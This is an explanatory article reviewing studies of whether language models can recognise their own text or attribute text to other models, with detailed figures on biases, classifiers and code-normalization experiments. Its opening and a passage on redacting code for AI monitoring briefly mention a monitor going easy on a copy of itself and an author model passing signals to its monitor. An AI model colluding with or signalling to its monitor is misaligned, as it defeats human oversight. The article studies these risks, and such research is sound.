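# How Language Models Tell One Another Apart: Surface Style, Perceived Quality and Capability

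## What it means for one language model to tell others apart

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words), computes an internal state for each token through several dozen layers, and uses the state at the last position to produce the next token. It repeats this step to write an essay, a chat reply or a Python function. Developers build these programs in two phases. Pretraining fits the model to a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in the stages that *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example dialogues, and preference training trains it to favour the better of two candidate answers.

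Language models now routinely grade one another's answers, review one another's code and monitor other AI systems for misbehaviour. A grader that can recognise its own work may favour it, and a monitor may be lenient with a copy of itself, so researchers have begun to measure how well models can identify the source of a text. These measurements cover several abilities, and a score means little unless the reader knows what the model was asked and how well it would have scored by guessing.

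### Why two models write differently

Post-training is much of the reason that models from different developers sound different despite training on overlapping data. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave pretrained models and their post-trained counterparts the same human-written openings and kept only continuations within 20% of the human original's length. Pangram, the most accurate of their AI-text detectors, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as AI-written, compared with 9.2% of the pretrained models' continuations. This result distinguishes assistants from pretrained models, but it doesn't show whether one company's assistant can be told apart from another's.

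Post-training can help a model tell others apart only if the recipes differ, and they do. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two open model families through post-training and had a model from the other family read their short stories. Training made Zephyr's stories 24 to 25% less surprising per token, but OLMo-2's only 7 to 9%. A recipe can also make a habit less common. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted 28 markdown features (the marks that produce headings, bold type and lists) in ten essays by the raw Llama 3.1 8B, but only five in the instruction-tuned version's essays. Ten essays from one model are thin evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that post-training always adds formatting.

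Distillation, or training one model on another's text, works against this divergence. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, suggest that text from OpenAI's GPT models is common in other developers' training data. A student model can pick up its teacher's phrasing, so a reader who judges by style may mistake the student for the teacher.

The remaining differences are in defaults, the choices a model makes where the prompt leaves it free. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, asked five models to solve MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with a prompt that allowed comments but didn't request them. Every GPT-5 solution included a docstring (a description in quotation marks at the top of a function), and the solutions averaged 18 lines. Grok 4 Fast's solutions averaged seven lines, and 17% included a docstring.

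### Is it mine, whose is it, and who is better?

Self-recognition is a model's ability to identify text it produced. Attribution is identifying which named model produced a text. Both concern identity, so their answers can be checked against a record of which program generated the text. Capability is what a model can do. Establishing it requires results on many tasks with checkable answers, since a weaker model will sometimes write the better answer.

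A study must also specify whether identifying a model means naming the exact model or only its family. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) offered ten exact models as candidates, three of them from OpenAI, so "GPT-4.1" is a wrong answer for a text by GPT-5. Choi and colleagues asked only for the model family, so the same guess would be correct in their study.

Some common proxies for capability are better than others. Pass@1 is the share of coding problems a model solves in a single attempt, checked by running its code. An Elo score is based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Under the standard formula, a 100-point lead predicts that voters will prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 64% of the time. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) uses Elo scores from the Arena leaderboard to measure capability. Voters can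 like an answer for its layout, so Elo scores partly reflect style.

A model can also answer one of these questions by using its answer to another. It may claim whichever text looks better as its own, or rate a text highly because the author is famous. To test for the first problem, St. Amand and colleagues gave the same models two nearly identical prompts, one asking "Which response is your original output?" and the other asking which response was of higher quality. Where the two sets of answers match, a recognition score may reflect the model's judgment of quality, and researchers still dispute how much self-recognition remains after accounting for this.

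### Style and substance

Surface style is whatever a meaning-preserving rewrite may change: length, layout, comments, word choice. Substance is what an output claims or does, and a difference in substance is one that a test or a fact-check would catch. These two functions differ only in style:

```python
def count_even(numbers: list[int]) -> int:
    """Return how many of the numbers are even."""
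    total = 0
    for number in numbers:
        # No remainder means the number is even
        if number % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

```python
def count_even(v0):
    v1 = 0
    for v2 in v0:
        if v2 % 2 == 0:
            v1 += 1
    return v1
```

The next two share their names, their layout and their lack of comments, and only one of them is correct:

```python
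def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for number in numbers:
        if number > best:
            best = number
    return best
```

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for number in numbers:
        if number > best:
            best = number
    return best
```

Given the list [-3, -1], the upper version returns -1 and the lower one returns 0.

Barkhordar and Thapa turned the definition of style into a normalization procedure that strips docstrings, comments and type annotations, renames local variables to v0, v1 and so on, and standardizes the formatting. When they reran the benchmark's tests, every solution from their five core models passed or failed as before. Their figures also show that style and capability can be only loosely related. On MBPP, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast both had a Pass@1 of 69.6%, but Haiku wrote a docstring in 98% of its solutions and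 Grok in 17%.

Style and capability are sometimes more closely linked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use. Post-training also shapes a model's style, so style and capability can change together across a set of models without either being evidence for the other in a new case.

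The boundary between style and substance is not always clear. If a test suite contains only positive numbers, both versions of the second function pass even though they differ in substance. One GPT-5 solution that Barkhordar and Thapa print includes a branch for empty input, which their normalization leaves in place. Without a test on empty input, that branch looks like extra length. The boundary is even harder to draw in prose, because a paraphrase that drops "probably" changes the claim.

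### Task formats and chance

Experiments put these questions to a model in a handful of formats, and the score for guessing differs between them.

| Format | What the model sees | What it must answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, own text | Its own text and another model's, on the same task | Which one is its own | 50% |
| Pairwise, named target | Two texts and the names of both authors | Which one the named model wrote | 50% |
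| Individual | One text | Whether the text is its own | 50% balanced; the raw figure depends on the mix |
| List of names | One text and a list of candidates | One name | 10% with ten equally frequent candidates |
| Conversation | One or more replies from a partner | The partner's model or family, from a list | One divided by the number of options |

Pairwise presentation gives the model more information, since it can compare the two texts. In this format, a score far below 50% is also evidence that the model can tell them apart. In Barkhordar and Thapa's experiment, DeepSeek-V3 picked its own solution over GPT-5's in only 30.5% of 239 pairs, which would be very unlikely if it could not tell the solutions apart.

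When a model has to pick each text's author from a list of names, a model that gives the same name every time scores 10% overall and 100% on that author's texts. A model that correctly labels all of its own texts in this format may therefore just be giving its own name every time.

Smaller choices also matter. St. Amand and colleagues placed the candidate text either in the user's message or among the model's own earlier turns, where it looks like something the model has already said. Researchers also differ in what they tell the model. In the individual format, St. Amand and colleagues told the model that half the texts were its own, while Barkhordar and Thapa gave no proportion.

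### Response policy

In the individual format, a model can score well by answering "no" every time. If one third of the items are its own, it will be right on the other two thirds, for a raw accuracy of 66.7%. With ten authors contributing equally, as in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, always answering "no" would be 90% accurate. A model's response policy is its general tendency to say "yes, that is mine", whatever the text.

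Balanced accuracy takes this out by scoring own and foreign texts separately and averaging:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of own texts accepted + share of others' texts rejected)

Constant refusal gives ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%. Constant acceptance gives ½ × (100% + 0%), again 50%. So does any policy that says "yes" equally often to both kinds of text, and the mix of items no longer matters. Barkhordar and Thapa's results on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, show how far the two measures can diverge when a third of the items are the model's own:

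| Model | "Yes" to own code | "Yes" to others' code | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% | 2% | 66.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31% | 24% | 59.1% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 89% | 39.6% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 87% | 38.4% | 50.9% |

GPT-5 falls short of 66.7% because it declined to answer 9.3% of the items, which count as errors in raw accuracy. Grok 4 Fast has the second-lowest raw accuracy, but its balanced score is the only one of the five that remains distinguishable from chance after correction for multiple tests, although the margin is small.

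Raw accuracy can also understate a model's ability. Bai and colleagues report that their models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500, and they read scores below 90%, the baseline for always saying "no", as failure. But a model that accepts 40% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's has some ability, with a balanced accuracy of 60%, even though its raw accuracy with ten authors is only 76%. A score below the baseline proves that a model says "yes" too often for its skill, but the model may still have some. The low precision and recall that Bai and colleagues also report are better evidence for their conclusion.

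A model's response policy isn't a fixed trait either. Both studies used the same release of DeepSeek-V3. It labeled almost none of the prose in Bai and colleagues' test as its own, but it did so for between 24% and 39% of the code in Barkhordar and Thapa's test, depending on the benchmark and on whose code it was. The prompts and the material both differed, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

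Psychologists describe this split using signal detection theory, in which sensitivity is how well a judge separates two kinds of item, and the criterion is how much evidence the judge requires before giving one answer instead of the other. Laubrock's pilot study shows the difference on a related question, whether a person or an AI had written a German chat message. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages, and they labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI. Laubrock also collected confidence ratings and computed from them how often a random AI message ranked as more AI-like than a random human one, where chance is 0.5. Opus 4.6 scored between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so it could separate the messages better than its labels suggested. Balanced accuracy uses only the final yes-or-no answers, so a result of 50% cannot show that a model lacks the information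 to tell items apart. The same limit applies to any test built on a model's discrimination.

Verdicts on quality also need a correction for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM judges (language models that score or compare other models' outputs) with human labels. On the MT-Bench comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human label 84.9% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, was 0.511. Chance probably explains only part of that gap, since 84.9% agreement with two equally frequent labels would give a kappa of about 0.70. The raw figure excludes comparisons that humans called a tie, and the difficulty of those cases may explain the rest of the gap.

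### Position bias

A model choosing between two texts may favour one position in the prompt regardless of which text is there, a tendency called position bias. Norman and colleagues show every pair in both orders and measure the bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first answer. Among their judges, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which favoured one position about 69% of the time. A related measure, the flip rate, is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is reversed.

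Position bias can favour the last answer, and it varies with the material. On SummEval, a set of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no position effect in DeepSeek V4 Flash and a strong pull towards the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5. Of 908 pairs on which the order affected Haiku's verdict, it chose the second answer both times in 794 and the first both times in one. Norman and colleagues had measured a bias of only 0.041 for the same model on MT-Bench. The difference may be because the summaries were closer in quality, since *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when the gap between the answers is small. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that post-training also made their small judges more sensitive to display order.

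In self-recognition tests, a model's choice can depend on the order in which the solutions appear. Barkhordar and Thapa repeated one of Claude Haiku 4.5's pairwise runs six months later. Haiku gave the same answer on 97.5% of items when the two solutions appeared in the same order as before, but picked the same solution only about three quarters of the time when the order had changed.

Random order keeps such a bias from systematically raising or lowering the score, though every choice made by position still pulls it towards 50%. St. Amand and colleagues go further and show every pair twice, once in each order. Neither precaution is enough if something else in the prompt changes with the order. Barkhordar and Thapa shuffled the solutions in their named-target task, but an early version of the prompt always listed the authors' names in the same order as the solutions. Eight of ten runs scored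 between 86% and 99%, because a judge only had to match the first name to the first solution.

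## How much authorship signal a model's text carries

A human or machine judge can identify which model wrote a text only if the text carries some trace of its author. Researchers look for that trace with a classifier, a separate program trained on labelled examples to predict which model wrote a text. If two models produced exactly the same distribution of texts, no classifier could beat guessing on new ones, so a score well above chance shows that a signal exists. A low score is weaker evidence that there is no signal, because a better classifier, or one trained on more examples, might have found one.

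### How the classifiers work

The simplest classifiers count words and ignore their order. They represent a text as a long list of numbers, one for each word or two-word phrase, usually weighted by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its basic form:

weight of a word in a text = count in the text × log(number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word)

Each word in a text gets a weight that rises with how often the text uses it and falls with how many other texts contain it. A word found in every text would get a weight of zero, but common software adds a constant so that words like "the" still count. Logistic regression then fits one coefficient per word for each candidate author. To classify a new text, the program multiplies each weight by its coefficient, adds up the products for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest total. The coefficients also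 show which words distinguish each author. Character-based versions do the same with short runs of letters and punctuation.

A fine-tuned encoder replaces the word counts with a pretrained neural network that converts the whole text into a vector. Researchers add a final layer with one output per candidate and train it, along with some or all of the network, on the labelled texts. An encoder can use word order and context, but it has no list of coefficients to inspect. Researchers have also trained classifiers on other material, such as normalized code and models' internal activations.

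### Five chat models and their habits

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 replies from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts for all five. They fine-tuned an encoder on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the rest. To find out where the signal was, they repeated the exercise with altered replies:

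| What the classifier receives | Accuracy (chance 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or markdown | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Markdown only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

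Much of the signal is in the vocabulary. A simple word-counting classifier reached 85.5% accuracy, and its largest coefficients belonged mostly to transitions and phrases of emphasis, such as "certainly" and "overall" for GPT-4o and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Claude even used "the" and "and" much less often than the other four models. Openings were especially revealing, since the first token alone gave about 50% accuracy.

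The signal behind these scores comes mainly from the model rather than from the prompts or sampling settings. Sun and colleagues tested classifiers on four smaller open models, training them on replies to one collection of prompts, and they still scored between 88% and 99% on replies to another, where chance is 25%. When Sun and colleagues varied only the sampling method of a single model, a classifier could barely separate the outputs, with at most 59.6% accuracy on any pair of methods.

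The authorship signal is weaker between models in the same family. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, where chance was again 25%. For pairs of sizes, accuracy ranged from 63.1% (14B and 32B) to 85.5% (14B and 72B).

Models can also acquire the signal from training data. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier told the two apart with only 59.8% accuracy, down from 96.5%. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's replies and the other on Gemma's. A classifier separated the copies with 98.9% accuracy, which is direct evidence that distillation passes on the teacher model's signal.

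All these scores depend on labelled examples. Accuracy on the four open models was 40.3% with ten training samples and kept rising until about 10,000 samples. A classifier's 97% shows how much authorship signal the text carries, but a language model asked who wrote a text usually gets no labelled examples and may detect much less of that signal.

### Rewriting and retraining

Having another model rewrite a text is an obvious way to remove its author's habits. In the table above, paraphrase and translation lowered accuracy by five to six percentage points. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) reports far larger drops. Armstrong used financial-risk summaries by seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, so chance accuracy is about 14%. Other models rewrote the summaries in four ways: round-trip translation into another language and back, paraphrase by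 a model from a different family than the author's, style transfer toward the register of the risk sections in companies' annual reports, and an evasion prompt with instructions to make the source harder to detect.

| Text | Word-based, trained on originals | Encoder, trained on originals | Character-based, trained on originals | Character-based, this rewrite in training | Character-based, only the other rewrites in training |
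|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% | – | – | – |
| Round-trip translation | 96.7% | 78.7% | 96.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% | 54.7% | 51.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Style transfer | 29.0% | 9.4% | 49.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |
| Evasion | 46.9% | 48.9% | 44.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the classifiers' training data. Sun and colleagues trained new classifiers on the paraphrased and translated replies, whereas Armstrong's large losses in accuracy all come from classifiers trained only on original text. Adding paraphrases to the character-based classifier's training data raised its accuracy on paraphrased text from 51.0% to 99.8%. The paraphrased text therefore still carried plenty of signal, but in a form the original classifier couldn't use.

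The two studies also differ in their subject matter, models and rewriters, and any of these could explain why Armstrong's retrained scores are even higher than Sun and colleagues'. Armstrong's 99.8% may also be inflated. Armstrong matched each author with a paraphraser from a different family, so if different authors had different paraphrasers, a retrained classifier could score partly by recognising the paraphraser. This wouldn't affect Sun and colleagues' result if, as their description suggests, GPT-4o mini rewrote everything.

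The encoder's accuracy after style transfer, 9.4%, is below chance, so the rewrites must have pushed texts towards particular wrong authors. Armstrong also built a classifier that could abstain when several authors remained plausible. It nearly always abstained on paraphrased text, but it gave a single wrong label to 41% of the style-transferred texts, and to 86% of those by one author. A text may therefore have been rewritten even if a classifier confidently attributes it to one author.

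After every rewrite, a classifier could still tell generated text from human text almost perfectly. The task was probably easier because the human texts were excerpts from company filings and the generated ones were summaries.

A language model that has learned another model's habits from ordinary text is much like a classifier trained only on original, unparaphrased text. It could fail to identify the author of a paraphrased text even when the authorship signal is still present.

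### Conversations

The studies so far classify single texts, while *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) uses short conversations on everyday matters such as booking a flight. A small Qwen model held the conversations with six base models, which ran under 40 system prompts (the hidden instructions an operator gives a chatbot). A classifier using words, characters and features such as punctuation and sentence length identified the base model with 98% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing.

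White and colleagues' classifier rarely confused even two sizes of one family, assigning only 5% of GPT-OSS-20B's conversations to GPT-OSS-120B. Sun and colleagues found much weaker separation among the Qwen2.5 models. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference, because White and colleagues' conversations averaged roughly 600 tokens, and Sun and colleagues found that accuracy across families levelled off beyond 256. Models in some families may be more alike than those in others, but one pair of sizes is too little evidence to establish that.

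Operators change system prompts far more often than base models, and collecting labelled conversations for every prompt is impractical. White and colleagues therefore trained a second program to decide whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same base model under the same system prompt. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random matching pair higher than a random non-matching pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. On system prompts absent from training, the AUC was 0.77 from one pair of conversations and 0.94 when they combined 50 conversations per agent. On five airlines' public chatbots, it was 0.87 from a single comparison after the researchers removed airline names, flight details and the opening turn.

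Two studies found opposite results on whether a longer conversation makes an author easier to identify. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models mathematical word problems, about half of them unanswerable. They then challenged each answer by asking "Are you sure?", asking the same question with the model's answer quoted, or suggesting that the answer should be 36. A word-counting classifier identified which model wrote the first answer (the second turn) with 59% accuracy, and a separate classifier identified which model wrote the reply to the challenge (the fourth turn) with 85% accuracy. Chance was 20% for both.

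White and colleagues split 24-turn conversations into three-turn chunks and found that the AUC fell from 0.88 for the opening chunk to 0.77 for chunks that reached past the sixth turn.

These results are compatible because the tasks were different. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked which of five models had written a reply. White and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano as the base model throughout and asked whether two chunks came from the same system prompt, so the decline they found doesn't show whether the base model becomes harder to recognise. Their program had also learned from the openings of short conversations, averaging fewer than five replies per agent, which made it less suited to later chunks.

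One explanation for the rise is that a challenge draws out behaviour that a first answer doesn't. When challenged on correct answers to solvable problems, GPT-4o stayed correct in over 99% of cases, while the DeepSeek model did so in 57% to 69%. Another explanation is that there were three times as many fourth-turn replies to learn from, three for each question. If the split between training and test data didn't keep those three together, the training set may have contained close variants of a test reply. Neither study isolates the effect of the turn number.

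The errors made by Lachenmaier and colleagues' classifier also fit Sun and colleagues' findings on inherited habits. At the second turn, the classifier labelled GPT-4o's answers as Microsoft's Phi-4 as often as it labelled them correctly. In a separate test, when Sun and colleagues left GPT-4o out of the training data but included Phi-4, the classifier assigned 55.9% of GPT-4o's replies to Phi-4. Phi-4's developers trained it on a large amount of synthetic text, which may be why the two models' replies look alike.

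### How much is style and how much is content

Style alone is enough to identify most authors in these experiments. Markdown with all the text blanked out, leaving only formatting such as headings and bullet points, still gave 73.1% accuracy among the five chat models. But formatting isn't necessary. When Sun and colleagues told four open models to answer in plain text, accuracy only fell from 96.3% to 91.4%, and it was 93.0% when they limited answers to one paragraph of 100 words. The cues overlap, so removing one leaves others that identify the model almost as well. The ablations therefore can't divide the signal into percentages of style and content.

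Word choice is harder to classify as style or content. "Certainly" is style, because deleting it doesn't change what the reply claims. But shuffled words also show which examples and details a reply included, so the 88.9% result for them reflects both style and content.

Sun and colleagues probably go too far in taking the high scores after paraphrase and translation as evidence that meaning matters more than exact wording. A Chinese translation can include an equivalent of "certainly", and a paraphrase may keep the original's length, order of points and even layout. The summaries are a better test because they compress every reply into one paragraph. The score on summaries was 58.1%, nearly three times chance, which suggests that the models differ in what they say. That score may still partly reflect style, since a summariser can copy its source's phrasing.

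Image captions make the role of content clearer, because every model describes the same picture. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected captions for 10,000 images from four models, and a classifier identified which model wrote 99.5% of the test captions. When they used three of the models and reduced each caption to keywords, accuracy was still 92.9%, where chance was 33%. This result doesn't rule out style, because keywords remove sentence structure but keep the model's vocabulary, and a longer caption may yield more of them. Counts of what the captions mention are more direct evidence of differences in content. Gemini 1.5 Pro's captions contained an average of 5.2 basic colour terms, compared with 2.1 in GPT-4o's.

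In a small user study by Tao and colleagues, participants who had studied 50 examples identified which of three candidates had written a caption 78% of the time. When an image generator drew pictures from the captions, however, a classifier trained on the pictures identified the caption's author only about 50% of the time. Many of the differences between the captions were in details that the generator failed to draw, such as exact shades and camera angles.

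In these studies, the content that identifies an author is mostly which details a model includes and how far it elaborates. Two models can differ in these choices and both be right, so even the part of the signal that remains after rewording is evidence of which model wrote the text, but not necessarily of which model is more capable.

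## Length, comments and formatting as recognition cues

A language model asked only "did you write this?" has no labelled examples, so it must rely on what it knows or assumes about its own style. Barkhordar and Thapa ran the most direct test of what models do in this situation. They used Python code because docstrings and line counts are easy to measure, and a benchmark's tests can confirm that changing these features hasn't broken the program.

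### The four tasks

Five core models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) wrote solutions for 257 problems from MBPP, 164 from HumanEval and 150 from DS-1000, a set of data-analysis problems. Seven more models, including Claude Opus 4.6, wrote solutions only for the MBPP problems.

Language models then judged the solutions in four tasks. Three concerned identity and used the pairwise, individual and named-target formats. In the fourth, the blind quality task, a model picked the better of two solutions without being told who wrote them. The individual task covered all three benchmarks, and the others covered only MBPP. The models answered with a single letter or word.

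Barkhordar and Thapa also calculated how seven fixed rules would have scored on each set of pairs. The rules were to choose the longer solution, the shorter one, the one with or without a docstring, the one with or without type hints (annotations such as `list[int]`), or the one with more comment lines. A tie counted as half right. If a judge scores no higher than the best rule, its score is no evidence that it used anything beyond that one feature. The comparison slightly favors the rules, because the best rule is whichever scored highest on those same pairs.

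To measure how well the code's author could be identified from the code alone, they trained a character-based classifier and tested it on the same two-way choices, using problems outside its training data. Finally, they repeated many of the judgments on normalized code, which has no docstrings, comments, type annotations or meaningful local names.

### Picking one's own solution from a pair

Barkhordar and Thapa ran 14 pairings of a judge with another author. The table lists them by how often the judge's own solution was longer.

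| Judge | Other author | Own solution is longer | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 81.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 78.8% | 75.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 64.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 47.9% | 49.6% |
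| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 45.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 39.5% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 31.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 29.3% | 69.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | GPT-5 | 2% | 41.1% | 58.9% |

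A judge's accuracy rises almost linearly with the share of pairs in which its own solution is longer (r = 0.93). Leaving out any one judge gives an r between 0.90 and 0.96. The same model can therefore look very good or very bad at recognising itself, depending on its opponent. Claude Haiku, for example, scored 83.9% against DeepSeek and 31.5% against GPT-5. Of the 14 accuracies, 11 differ from 50% after correction for multiple tests, even though the average of all 14 is about 53%, close to chance.

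A judge with no knowledge of its own style could produce this pattern. Suppose it picks the longer solution in a share p of pairs, whoever wrote it, and its own solution is the longer one in a share L of pairs. Then:

accuracy = p × L + (1 − p) × (1 − L)

With p = 0.77, accuracy would rise from 23% when the judge's solution is never the longer one to 77% when it always is. That is a slope of 0.54, which matches what Barkhordar and Thapa found across the 14 pairings. The judges' actual choices roughly fit this too. In 12 of the 14 pairings, they picked the longer solution between 59% and 87% of the time. The exceptions are GPT-5 against Claude Haiku and against Gemini, where GPT-5 picked the longer solution only about half the time. Nearly all of those two models' solutions have docstrings, as GPT-5's do, so GPT-5 may have relied on documentation, which usually makes code longer, rather than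 on length itself.

A high score could still mean that a model knows its own code is long, but this is doubtful, mainly because models with short code also claimed the longer code. DeepSeek's solutions were usually shorter than its opponent's in all three of its pairings, yet it claimed the other model's code about 70% of the time. If it had known its own style, it could have picked the shorter solution and scored well above chance. Its choices better fit the quality heuristic, in which a model claims the better-looking text as its own.

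Length doesn't fully explain Claude Haiku's results against GPT-5. Given how often Haiku picked the longer solution, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 43%, but Haiku scored 31.5%. Something else in GPT-5's code must have led Haiku to pick it. Type hints are a candidate, because a rule based on them tells these two models apart 76.1% of the time, more often than length does.

The results also depend somewhat on the prompt. With a reworded question, Haiku's score against GPT-5 rose to 39.0% and DeepSeek's to 40.2%, both still below chance. Position bias was sometimes large (Gemini chose the first solution in 75% of its pairs with GPT-5), but correcting for it changed each accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

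### GPT-5 against Grok, step by step

GPT-5 picked its own solution over Grok's in 195 of 238 pairs (81.9%). Choosing the longer solution would be right in 97.5% of the same pairs, and choosing the solution with a docstring would be right in 91.8%, so GPT-5's result is not strong evidence of self-recognition.

GPT-5's individual choices suggest that it was using the docstring as a cue. In 199 pairs, only GPT-5's solution had a docstring, and GPT-5 chose that solution 85.4% of the time. In the other 39 pairs, both solutions had one, and GPT-5 was right in 25, which is within the range expected from guessing.

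Normalization removed every docstring and comment. It shortened GPT-5's average solution from 18.2 lines to 10.3 and Grok's from 7.3 to 6.1, so GPT-5's was still usually the longer one. The two solutions became identical in 27 pairs, which Barkhordar and Thapa excluded. On the rest, GPT-5 did no better than guessing:

| Method of choosing | Original code | Normalized code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.9% | 45.2% |
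| "Choose the longer solution" | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Trained classifier | 99.2% | 93.9% |

The normalized code still contained enough information to identify the author in most pairs. GPT-5 could have scored about 85% using length alone, so its failure is further evidence that it had been relying on documentation. The classifier scored higher than that by using patterns that GPT-5 either couldn't detect or didn't associate with its own code.

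Another possible reason for GPT-5's drop is that variable names such as v0 and v1 make both solutions look unlike anything GPT-5 would write. The normalization removes all the cues at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered.

Most of the other reruns also moved towards chance. Across the pairwise and named-target tasks, ten of the twelve results on normalized code were between 43.6% and 57.8%, and none of the ten differed significantly from chance after correction. DeepSeek's accuracy against GPT-5 rose from 30.5% to 56.5%, as expected if the cue had been misleading it. One of the two exceptions was Claude Haiku against GPT-5, at 35.3%. Haiku picked the longer normalized solution in 64.5% of pairs, but its own solution was longer in only 16%. The confidence intervals for the other ten results extend up to 14 points from chance, so these samples can rule out only large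 effects.

Code can often be traced to its author even after normalization. Barkhordar and Thapa's classifier still identified the author in 93% to 96% of GPT-5's normalized pairs and in 58% to 83% of the others. When the classifier chose among all five core models, normalization lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 40.7%, where chance is 20%. The signal seems to survive even better in JavaScript. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports 95.8% accuracy among five models and 88.5% among twenty. Its classifiers remained effective after comment removal and mangling, which replaces names with short meaningless ones. The paper attributes this to patterns they had learned in program structure and data flow. Some proposals for AI monitoring similarly redact code before a model reviews it, to prevent the author from passing signals to the monitor. This evidence suggests that redaction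 removes the cues untrained models use most, but that a trained classifier could still identify the author.

### Judging one solution at a time

In the individual task, a model saw only one solution at a time, and most of the apparent self-recognition disappeared. Balanced accuracy ranged from 49.4% to 58.2% across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Only two results, both Grok's, were distinguishable from chance after correction. The higher one was on DS-1000, where Grok labeled 89% of its own solutions as its own, but also 72% of other models' solutions.

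GPT-5 never answered "yes" on the 1,668 single solutions it was tested on, so its balanced accuracy of 50% is weak evidence about its ability. When it declined to answer, it typically wrote that it could not know whether it had written the code. DeepSeek gave a mix of answers on all three benchmarks, so its results are more informative. Its "yes" rates for its own code and for other models' code never differed by more than nine percentage points.

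Grok made little use of an obvious cue on MBPP. It rarely wrote docstrings, whereas Claude Haiku, one of the two other models in its test, nearly always did. Rejecting solutions with docstrings would have ruled out most of Haiku's code, but Grok labeled as its own 76% of the solutions it had written and 72% of those by the other two models.

### Naming another model's code

Barkhordar and Thapa tested 17 combinations of judge, pair and target in the named-target task. The easiest pair was Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, whose solutions can be told apart by length alone 89.0% of the time. Grok-Code-Fast-1, a coding model from xAI, correctly identified Haiku's solution in 81.6% of pairs and DeepSeek's in 69.0%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified Haiku's solution 77.3% of the time but DeepSeek's only 27.1% of the time. It picked the same solution for both questions in 90% of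 pairs, usually the longer, documented one.

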